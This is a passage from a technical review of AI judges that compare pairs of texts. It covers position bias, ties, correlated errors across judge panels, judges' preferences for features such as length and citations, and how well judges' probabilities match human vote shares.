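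Brocai and Becker avoided this by using human judgments to measure the gaps. Teachers had compared the school texts (from the CLEAR collection) for readability, and people had rated the student essays (from ASAP 2.0) from 1 to 6. The six AI judges saw pairs drawn from 200 texts of each kind, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then compared the judges' consistency on the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human judgments and the quarter with the largest.

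| Judge | CLEAR: close | CLEAR: far | CLEAR: flips to first | ASAP: close | ASAP: far | ASAP: flips to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 53% | 100% |
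| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 78% | 95% | 86% |

In both collections, every judge was more consistent on pairs that human raters had rated far apart. This is much better evidence for the shift model, since a judge's flips can't affect the gaps between human ratings.

Four of the six judges mostly favoured the first text in CLEAR and the second in ASAP. For GPT-5.4-mini, the flips imply a b of about +1.7 in one collection and −1.7 in the other. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's shift on one task and reuse the number for another.

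The shift also seems to vary from pair to pair within a task. The four open-weight judges ran without random sampling, so if b were constant, all of a judge's flips in a task would go the same way. Most did, but 11% of Ministral-3-3B's flips in CLEAR went against the majority.

### What close-pair flips cost

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about these flips. If two texts are about equally good, the two verdicts are almost equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model, so a flip is little evidence of a bad judge. A flip is a real error when one text is much better than the other. They simulated several judges that each agreed with human votes 60% of the time but disagreed on different pairs. The judges whose disagreements fell on pairs with a large gap in quality produced much worse rankings.

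The results for their real judges fit this argument. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one. The correlation was 0.25 for consistency on close pairs and 0.13 for the direction of the flips. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant. Twelve points from six judges is a small sample, but the far-pair correlation is still about 0.85 without Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, and the pattern also appears within each collection.

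Gemma-3-4B behaves much like the noiseless judge with a large b. On nearly all close pairs, it picked whichever text came first in both orders. But when it chose the same text in both orders, it was right often enough to rank the CLEAR texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano (0.676 against 0.691). Brocai and Becker point out that its ranking can't separate texts in the middle.

Some of the far-pair correlation has a less interesting explanation. The human gold standard determines which pairs count as far. If a judge assesses quality differently from the teachers, some pairs that are far apart for the teachers will be close for the judge, and it will flip on those. Far-pair consistency then partly measures agreement with the teachers, so we would expect more consistent judges to produce rankings closer to theirs. Brocai and Becker give the same explanation for the remaining far-pair flips.

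The likelihood argument is also limited because likelihood measures how surprising a flip is, not how far it moves the fitted scores. In a Bradley–Terry fit, where p is the fitted probability that X wins, a win for X raises the score difference in proportion to 1 − p, and a loss lowers it in proportion to p. Turning a win into a loss therefore shifts the adjustment by the same total, (1 − p) + p = 1, whether the pair is close or lopsided. Flips in close pairs have little effect on a ranking because each text appears in many comparisons, where the flips tend to cancel, and because swapping two neighbours barely lowers a rank correlation.

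Training data usually has only one comparison per answer, so position bias can't cancel within a pair. If the order is random, the network learns from something like the flattened curve. If the order is not random, for example because a new model's answer always comes first, the shift gives that model's style a systematic advantage. Position bias probably does the least harm when the judge is used to rank distinct texts.

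Brocai and Becker acknowledge that both collections come from education, that the judges are small, and that close pairs will matter more as developers compare models of nearly equal strength. The essay ratings are whole numbers, so 28% of the ASAP pairs have a gap of zero. Leaving out those pairs didn't change the pattern and slightly improved every judge's match with the human ranking.

### The size of the shift in recent judges

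*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a shift for three judges that compared summaries of news articles. Its parameter β is half of b, because the paper adds β to one answer's score and subtracts β from the other's.

| Judge | β | b | Picks the second of two equal summaries | Flips to first | Flips to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
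| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

The percentages exclude ties. The flip counts give an independent check on b through the e^(2b) formula. They imply −0.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −1.16 for GPT-4o-mini, both close to the fitted values. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they imply −3.3, but because only one flip was towards the first position, the uncertainty is wide enough to include the fitted −4.7. At b = −4.7, averaging both orders leaves only about 4% of the slope near zero.

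GPT-4o-mini favours the second summary here, but Yagubyan found that its majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 general questions. The layout of the prompt may be one reason for the difference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. They kept the summaries to about the same length, because judges otherwise preferred the longer one 74% of the time. The judges had to pick a winner, and they reversed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs.

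| Judge | Article before: first twice / second twice | Implied b | Article after: first twice / second twice | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | +2.0 | 7.2% / 25.5% | −0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | +0.6 | 11.3% / 12.3% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | +0.1 | 8.4% / 40.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | −0.2 | 10.2% / 35.8% | −0.6 |

In seven of the eight rows and layouts, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article changed DeepSeek-V3.1's shift by 2.6, which is more than enough to turn an even split into 90%. This pattern isn't a general rule, because Brocai and Becker's essay prompt also put the source text before the essays, and most of their judges favoured the second essay, which was further from the source text.

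Flip rates alone can be misleading. For example, GPT-5-mini with the article first flipped on 27% of pairs but had almost no overall preference for either position. Those flips must come from ordinary noise or from shifts that favored different positions on different pairs.

Zarei and colleagues also found that the summaries in flipped pairs were only slightly more similar on average (0.876) than those in consistent pairs (0.868). This doesn't contradict the shift model, because two summaries can use similar words and still differ in quality, and nearly all the pairs were alike. The study has no human labels, so its flips can't be placed on a choice curve.

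These sizes come from inexpensive or older judges. The strongest models available in late 2026 are in neither table, and their shifts may be much smaller.

### Estimating the shift together with quality

A researcher can estimate the shift instead of averaging it away. DIAL, the method of Cai and colleagues, fits a separate set of item scores and a separate shift, b, for each judge at the same time. This avoids the flattening because the fit separates b from the scores.

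Showing a pair in both orders is the simplest way to separate b from quality, but not the only way. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A. The three log-odds are

(A − B + b) + (B − C + b) + (C − A + b) = 3b

where A, B and C stand for the judge's scores. The scores cancel, so a third of the sum is the shift, even though no pair appeared twice. The method fails if the researcher always shows new models first and old models second. A shift towards the first answer then looks identical to higher quality in every new model.

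After removing the shifts, DIAL estimates the scale on which the judges largely agree, then uses human votes to stretch, shrink or reverse it. Ranking 20 models from human votes alone would require estimating 19 score differences, but with the simplest version of this scale, the votes are needed to estimate only one number. A weight controls how much the fit relies on the AI judges, and DIAL chooses the weight whose scores best predict human votes left out of the fit. If the judges' shared scale is poor, a lower weight lets the human votes change it.

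Cai and colleagues tested this on human votes from three datasets and over 410,000 judgments by 21 AI judges. The judges' fitted shifts differed in size and sign. In one test, they kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons for five order-sensitive judges and added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's performance stayed stable.

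Treating the position shift b as constant is a weak point, because there is evidence that shifts vary between pairs. In a simulation where shifts varied with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the estimated average shift rose from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below the error of 0.68 from ignoring order. In the real data, a single scale fitted to all prompts did not match human votes on the non-English ones, and removing position bias does not fix that kind of disagreement.

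### Position effects in people

People are also sensitive to order. *JudgeLM* (2023) cites research on position effects in human decisions going back to 1984. But very few tests have swapped the order when people choose between AI answers.

The largest test of position bias in both human and AI judges is in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each pair of answers on a smartphone, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, the people and GPT-4 each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time.

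Two features of the study probably push these figures up. First, Watts and colleagues took the majority of the three human votes. If each person prefers an answer with probability 90%, two individual verdicts agree 82% of the time, but two majorities agree 95% of the time. Second, the models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that were poor at Indian languages, so many gaps in quality between answers must have been well above any plausible b/κ. A judge with a substantial shift could still score over 90% on such pairs.

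Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 crowd workers judge 750 pairs. They reported that order biased 20% of the human judgments, compared with 32% for Vicuna, an early open model. GPT-4 chose the first answer in both orders in 17% of pairs and the second in 6%. A judge choosing at random would do each in about 24% of pairs.

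For humans, Koo and colleagues report only the larger of the two directions, 20%. A rater with no position preference who picks the better answer 72% of the time would also choose the first position twice in 20% of pairs, and the second twice in another 20%. So noise alone could explain the human figure. GPT-4's numbers imply a b of about 0.5, even though it flipped on only 23% of pairs. GPT-4 quite possibly had less noise and a larger shift than the crowd workers.

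Human swap tests are scarce partly because showing each pair in both orders doubles the cost of a comparison, which is trivial for an AI judge but not for people. Raters may also remember their first choice, and giving the second order to someone else, as in SAGE, mixes position effects with differences in taste. The public datasets that Cai and colleagues used, for example, have at most one human label for each pair of answers. DIAL has no position term for people and assumes that their position shift is zero.

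Researchers could estimate the human shift without repeats, using the same cancelling method as for AI judges, if they recorded the display order. A cruder method is to count votes by position when the order is random. In the Chatbot Arena data that Cai and colleagues used, 2,771 human votes went to answer "a" and 2,659 to answer "b". If the letters follow the order on the screen, the implied shift is about 0.04, which is within chance. Opposite shifts in different people would cancel out in this average, as they would in the 5.1-point difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but it suggests that the crowd as a whole has a much smaller shift than many AI judges.

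### Ties

When a rater must pick a winner, it votes even on near-equal pairs, and the votes don't record that the pair was close. Zhang and colleagues show that forced choices can't reveal how often the rater would have declared a tie. A 60/40 split could come from a rater who always has a preference, or from one who has a preference half the time and splits 60/40 when it does. If a judge has a position shift, most of the hidden ties go to the answer in the favoured position.

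Offering an "equal" option can make verdicts depend more on order. Without the option, a noiseless judge with a shift of s = b/κ, measured in units of quality, gives verdicts that depend on order for true gaps up to s. If the judge can declare a tie, and does so whenever the perceived gap is below a threshold t, there are two cases.

- If t is smaller than s, full reversals occur only for gaps below s − t. But from there up to s + t, the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.
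- If t is larger than s, there are no full reversals, and the judge declares a tie in both orders for gaps below t − s. Its verdict still depends on order between t − s and t + s.

The range of gaps over which the order of the answers affects the judgment widens from s to s + t in one case and to 2s in the other, even though full reversals become rarer.

Zarei and colleagues found this pattern when they added the option of a tie. Full reversals fell in seven of eight settings, but the share of pairs whose verdict changed at all between orders rose in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, while a further 26.4% of pairs received a tie in only one order. The simple model predicts 28.6% for these one-order ties if gaps are evenly spread over the relevant range.

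The model doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-V3.1's results. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the new option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversal rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The wording of the choices evidently affected its answers even though it rarely chose the new option.

The tie option worked better when judges compared the summaries on separate criteria, such as fluency and informativeness, and first wrote an analysis of each. Adding both the tie option and the analysis to judging by criterion reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44–65%. Most of the consistent verdicts were ties, though, with judges declaring a tie in both orders in 51–67% of comparisons and picking the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%. Ties may be the right verdict for near-identical summaries, but nobody asked people whether they saw the summaries as equal.

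In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did, though both had the same three options. The difference was largest on bad answers. When human annotators had marked both answers as containing hallucinations (invented facts), GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues looked at some examples and concluded that people had a higher threshold for calling an answer good, while a confidently stated falsehood could mislead GPT-4.

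Some of the difference in tie rates comes from how the researchers counted votes. They recorded a tie when the three annotators gave three different verdicts, so disagreement raised the human tie rate, while GPT-4 had only one vote. Picking a winner can also be reasonable, since one of two flawed answers may be less harmful, and people picked one in over half of these cases. But if GPT-4 failed to notice the hallucinations, it based its preference on something else, such as fluency. Swapping the order of the answers would not reveal this error, because GPT-4 could prefer the more fluent answer in both positions.

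## Disagreement among human raters and among AI judges

A second judge can catch an error that the first makes in both orders of the answers, unless it makes the same error. Human raters also disagree when nobody is wrong, because their tastes differ, whereas a single AI judge has one view of each pair.

### One view in place of many

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. An AI judge picks A every time. The judge matches the majority, but its choices don't show that 40 people preferred B, and running it again won't change that. A Bradley–Terry fit to the people's votes gives a quality gap of 0.41, while no finite gap fits the judge's choices.

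Even so, the judge can look more reliable than the people. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

If 60% of human raters prefer answer A, a judge that picks A in a random 60% of its runs would reproduce the split but agree with individual raters only 52% of the time. A judge that always picks A would agree with them 60% of the time, so a developer who selects judges by their agreement with individual votes will prefer it, even though it ignores the minority. A judge could instead state the split as a probability, or the developer could replace the single judge with a panel of different models.

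### Nine models, about two independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges contains. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about short texts. In two datasets, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each question also had answers from 100 people.

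Kohli took the human majority as the correct answer, marked each model right or wrong on 1,000 questions per dataset, and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

This equals k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. In the main dataset (MNLI), ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 votes. Five models were worth 2.0, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6.

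Kohli also simulated how often the majority would be right if the models kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
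| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer can't use the best model instead, because identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. Choosing models from different companies helps little. In the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the models reason before they answered raised the average correlation to 0.46.

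Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because the correct answer is defined as the one most people chose, so only the models can be marked wrong for a mistake that most of them share. On the 51 main-dataset questions that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the model panel's answer, so in many of these errors the models agreed with a large minority of people.

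The panel did not reproduce the human split either. On the third of questions where people disagreed most, about 35% of the panel's votes would have to change to match the human proportions. Nine people drawn at random would also miss the exact split, but by less, about 18% on average for a question that divides the population 45/35/20.

### When judges agree against the voter

Votes between chatbot answers are harder to interpret, because there is usually only one vote per pair. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study from late 2026, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The researchers used the three cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to test whether errors coincide. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where each had picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent,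 this would have happened on 3.5% of those pairs.

The majority vote of all five judges did not beat the best single judge. Its ranking of nine chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.89 for Haiku alone and 0.89 for Flash-Lite alone.

The researchers point out that an unusual voter would make the judges' errors coincide, just as a shared bias would. Suppose most people would prefer one answer in each pair, a voter picks the other one 25% of the time, and each judge does so 15% of the time, all independently. Each judge then disagrees with the voter on 32.5% of pairs. Multiplying the three judges' rates would give 3.4% of pairs on which all three disagree with the voter, but in this example they do so on 15.6%. That reproduces the observed result almost exactly, even though the invented judges share no bias. The 25% rate is plausible, since two such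 voters would agree 62.5% of the time, close to the 63% and 66% in the studies that Feng and colleagues cite.

Averages over many votes are better evidence, because the quirks of single voters largely cancel. All five judges scored the answers from Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than the voters did, by 0.03 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For answers from Anthropic's models, GPT-6 Luna's scores were 0.25 higher than the voters', while Haiku's and Flash-Lite's were about 0.1 lower. The judges thus seem to differ from human preference in some ways they share and some they don't, although the sample had only one model each from Mistral and Alibaba.

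On September 30, 2026, the Arena team published its own comparison of twelve AI judges, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The judges assessed 1,460 English-language pairs from that year and agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter picked it only 60.6% of the time. Because each pair had only one vote, this could mean that people split about 60/40 on each of these pairs and the judges always sided with the majority, as in the example of the 100 people. It could also mean that people were nearly unanimous on every pair and the judges were wrong on almost 40% of them.

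### Texts that divide people also divide models

A panel could still be useful if its members disagreed about the same items as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that models and people did disagree about the same items when classifying political texts. The researchers took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 published studies and selected 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers answered independently, using the same written instructions.

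If a share p of the models answers yes, two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), the same formula as for repeated verdicts. In the seven studies where people agreed most, this probability averaged 0.075 when all three people gave the same answer and 0.250 when they were split. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

Kohli's panel shows a weaker version of this pattern, with the models' votes more divided on questions that divided people (rank correlation 0.30). The two studies are compatible, since models can disagree more on contested items and still give the wrong proportions. A probability of 0.25 means that only about two of the thirteen models dissented. Disagreement among models can therefore help a developer decide which items to send to people, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, but it is a poor estimate of how people would split.

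It is also unclear how far this result applies to preferences. When the researchers rewrote unclear instructions for one study, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so vague instructions had caused much of their disagreement. Clearer instructions could also settle some preference comparisons, for example by telling raters to ignore length, but raters would then be applying the developer's taste instead of their own.

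### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and compare how well a judge agrees with that label to how well people agree with each other. This comparison is unfair to people. Suppose every pair of answers splits people 60/40, with different people in the minority each time, and a judge behaves like one randomly chosen person. The judge matches the majority label 60% of the time, but two people match each other only 52% of the time, so the judge seems better than the people it is equivalent to.

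*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in nine students' ratings of how readable 124 pieces of code were. An AI judge, Mistral Large, agreed with the students' median rating at 0.28, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students agreed with each other at only 0.23, so the judge appeared to do better. But each student agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40, which removed the judge's apparent lead. With so few pieces of code, the difference between 0.40 and 0.28 could be chance.

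Looking only at contested items adds a second distortion. Three people rated how well summaries of code captured the code's content. On summaries where all three ratings differed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while their agreement with each other was about zero. The human figure is low because the researchers selected these summaries for disagreement among those same three ratings.

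To measure the effect of this selection, He and colleagues treated one of the three human raters as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

Newer models did no better overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with the pooled ratings significantly less than a held-out person did in all nine combinations of task, criterion and programming language. Some of this shortfall may arise because the models rate more harshly or leniently than people do, which would not affect a choice between two answers.

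Nakamura and colleagues compared models with individual people, so pooled labels did not inflate their results. All the recent models in their study agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

### The part played by ties

A small test suggests that AI judges agree with each other much more than people do. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) compared AI-written research proposals on criteria such as novelty and clarity. Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, gave exactly the same verdict in 82% of 150 comparisons, and two human researchers did so in 44%.

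Most of the difference comes from ties. The two people preferred opposite proposals in 10.0% of the comparisons, against 6.7% for the two judges. In another 46%, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Most of these ties came from the same person, who called ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The other person and the judges each called ties in at most 17% of comparisons on any criterion. On clarity, the two people gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never preferred opposite proposals.

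Excluding comparisons where only one rater declared a tie, the humans agreed 81% of the time and the judges 92%, which shrinks the gap from 38 points to 11. The procedures also differed, as the humans ranked four proposals at once while the judges saw them in pairs. With only two people and ten topics, the test mainly shows that people can differ in how readily they call a tie, even when they rarely disagree about which proposal is better.

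### Length, bold text and citations

To identify what judges' departures from human preference have in common, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, related them to measurable features of the answers. Their model, called Bridge, assumes that

judge's score = β·(human score) + γ₁·x₁ + γ₂·x₂ + …

Ignoring ties, the human score is the log-odds that people prefer the second answer, and the judge's score is the log-odds that the judge does. Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. If every γ is zero, the judge's scores differ from the human scores only in scale, with β above 1 when the judge's preferences are more extreme. A positive γ means that the feature counts more in its favor with the judge than with people.

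Nobody observes the human score directly, but solving the equation for it gives

human score = (judge's score − γ₁·x₁ − γ₂·x₂ − …) / β

A logistic regression that predicts human votes from the judge's log-odds and the features can then estimate β and every γ together. The researchers calculated the log-odds from the probabilities a model assigned to each verdict, or from about 50 runs.

They applied Bridge to six judges and 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Three features had a significant effect:

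| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

For example, if people are evenly split and the second answer is one standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1 picks it only 37% of the time. This is consistent with the common finding that AI judges favour long answers, because γ measures the judge's preference relative to people's. A judge that favours long answers has a negative γ if people favour them even more.

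All six judges differ from people in the same directions and in similar proportions. The creativity effect is always between 59% and 68% of the length effect. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges inherited common biases from similar training. The pattern could also arise because all six calculations use the same human votes. If voters strongly prefer long, creative answers and none of the judges shares that preference, every judge will show the same pattern.

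Noise in the judges could also contribute. Bridge attributes the judges' whole departure from human ratings to the listed features and has no term for other errors. If a judge misreads quality at random, and longer answers tend to be better, length will help predict the votes and its γ will be negative, even when the judge values length exactly as people do. Noise can't easily explain the positive effect of bold text, because that would require people to dislike bold.

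The direction of a bias can change with the task and the human raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between answers to scientific questions. Length had no clear effect on the researchers' choices, but two of the four AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers.

Both the researchers and the four AI judges favoured answers that cited a wider range of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges. More citations in total lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with the researchers and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a judge trained as a reward model, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen.

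Larger effects could come from stronger tastes or from less noise. The ratio between two effects is more informative, because noise shrinks both. For people, the number of citations mattered about twice as much as their diversity, while for Llama, diversity mattered more than three times as much as their number. So noise can't be the only difference between them. The people could also open the cited sources, while the judges saw only the answers.

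Different features matter in longer work, such as complete data analyses. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human votes with those of three AI judges on 500 pairs of analyses. People chose the report with more figures 13.0 percentage points more often than the judges did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3 points more often. The judges more often chose the analysis in which the AI agent had made more tool calls and generated more files.

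### What averaging removes

If all the judges overrate the same feature, adding more judges doesn't correct for it. Averaging the four judges in the citation study would still give source diversity a weight of about 6.5 points, compared with 1.8 for people. The judges' weights for the total number of citations vary more, so averaging would reduce the effect of an unusual judge such as Skywork.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k judges then has an error variance of

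σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The first term comes from what the judges share and doesn't depend on k, while the second comes from what is particular to each judge and shrinks towards zero as k grows. Dividing σ² by this variance gives k/(1 + (k − 1)·ρ), the formula for effective votes. The variance leaves out any bias that every judge has to the same degree, which shifts the average by its full amount whatever the size of the panel.

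In one of Arbuzov's examples, twelve evaluators have independent noise across repeated judgments, but their lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their verdicts makes the result much more repeatable, because it reduces the noise to 29% of a single evaluator's. It hardly reduces the bias, because the panel is only as effective at that as 1.1 evaluators with independent biases.

Averaging more runs of one judge therefore reduces only its repeat noise, while averaging over more judges also reduces the effect of each judge's own bias. In the table below, repeat noise, a judge's own bias and the bias it shares with other judges each have a variance of 1.

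| Labels averaged | Repeat noise | Own bias | Shared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One judge, nine runs | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 2.11 |
| Nine judges, one run each | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 100 judges, one run each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 |

The formula also applies to people, but the error that remains in a large sample depends on the aim. If the aim is to learn what a population prefers on average, any preference its members all share is part of the target. The error in a sample of people then comes only from their individual tastes and inconsistency, and it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Adding more AI judges does not remove the biases they share with each other but not with people. If the aim is factual accuracy, adding more people does not remove their shared mistakes either.

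*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* shows both kinds of error. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite, the researchers drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts and checked how often each sample favoured the same chatbot as the full set of human votes. With 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite, at least 95% of samples matched the human favourite for 22 of the 23 pairs. Samples of human votes had to include 50 or more votes to reach 95% for eight of the pairs, but they reached it for all 23.

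Among the other judges, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach 95% at any sample size on eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna, which ran without reasoning, failed on 16. For some of these pairs, the wrong chatbot had the higher win rate with the judge, so more verdicts would only make the wrong answer more certain.

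## Whether a judge's stated probabilities match human votes

An AI judge that gives a probability, such as 60% for answer A, can represent the minority of people that a single verdict leaves out. This works only if about 60% of people would choose A, but judges' probabilities often measure something else.

### Two meanings of 60%

A stated probability of 60% for answer A can be a majority confidence (a 60% chance that most people prefer A) or a vote share (60% of people prefer A). Researchers often test one interpretation and draw conclusions about the other.

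Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give an example in which 60% of people choose one label and a model predicts that label with 100% confidence. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of a hundred pairs, and a judge always picks the majority's answer with 100% confidence. Its confidence about which answer the majority prefers is perfectly calibrated, because it is certain and always right. But its probabilities overstate the majority's vote share by 40 points on every pair, and a reward model trained on them would learn that nobody prefers the other answer. A judge that gave 60% for the same picks would match the vote shares exactly, but would look badly underconfident about which answer the majority prefers.

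A judge may also be unsure which answer most people prefer. If it gives a 75% probability that A has the majority, and the majority is 60% whichever answer has it, the expected vote share for A is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The expected vote share equals the probability that A has the majority only if people are unanimous or the judge gives each answer a 50% chance of having the majority.

A predicted vote share of 50% is therefore ambiguous too. People may be evenly split, or they may all prefer the same answer and the judge can't predict which. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty because collecting more human votes reduces the judge's uncertainty but not the disagreement between people. A reward model trained on 50% as a soft label would treat the unanimous pair as a near-tie.

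### Four ways to get a probability

The probabilities a judge gives to the tokens "A" and "B" measure how much its own choice would vary if it were run repeatedly on the same prompt. They don't necessarily match how much choices vary between people. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the token probabilities measure only the uncertainty left after that reasoning.

Repeated sampling counts how often each answer wins over several runs, so it also includes variation in the judge's reasoning. But the estimate is imprecise, since ten runs give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

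A developer can also ask the judge for a number, and the number's meaning depends on the question. The answer to "How confident are you?" is the judge's stated confidence in its own verdict, while the answer to "What proportion of people would prefer A?" is its estimate of the vote share.

Finally, the judge can score both answers. A score difference isn't a probability until someone fits a conversion to human votes, as Kargi and Salinas did with β. *OSCAR* (2026) fits a slope and an intercept:

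P(people prefer A) = σ(intercept + slope × (score of A − score of B))

The intercept allows for voters who lean towards one side of the comparison. On votes left out of the fit, the average logarithmic loss was between 0.56 and 0.57 for three versions of the scores, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. A forecaster who always gave one of the two answers a 75% chance, and was right 75% of the time, would get 0.56. The scores therefore help predict votes, but they are far from enough to predict each one.

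### Calculating calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the judge's predictions into groups with similar probabilities and compares the average probability in each group with how often the predicted outcome occurred. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |average probability − observed frequency|

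The table shows an invented judge's predictions for 100 pairs, with many human votes on each.

| Judge's probability for its pick | Pairs | Pick matches the majority | Average vote share of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 90% | 70% |
| 75% | 30 | 80% | 62% |
| 55% | 20 | 50% | 50% |

When the judge's probabilities are compared with the majority, each gap is 5 points, so the ECE is 5 points. When the same probabilities are compared with the votes, the gaps are 25, 13 and 5 points, and the ECE rises to 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 17.4 points.

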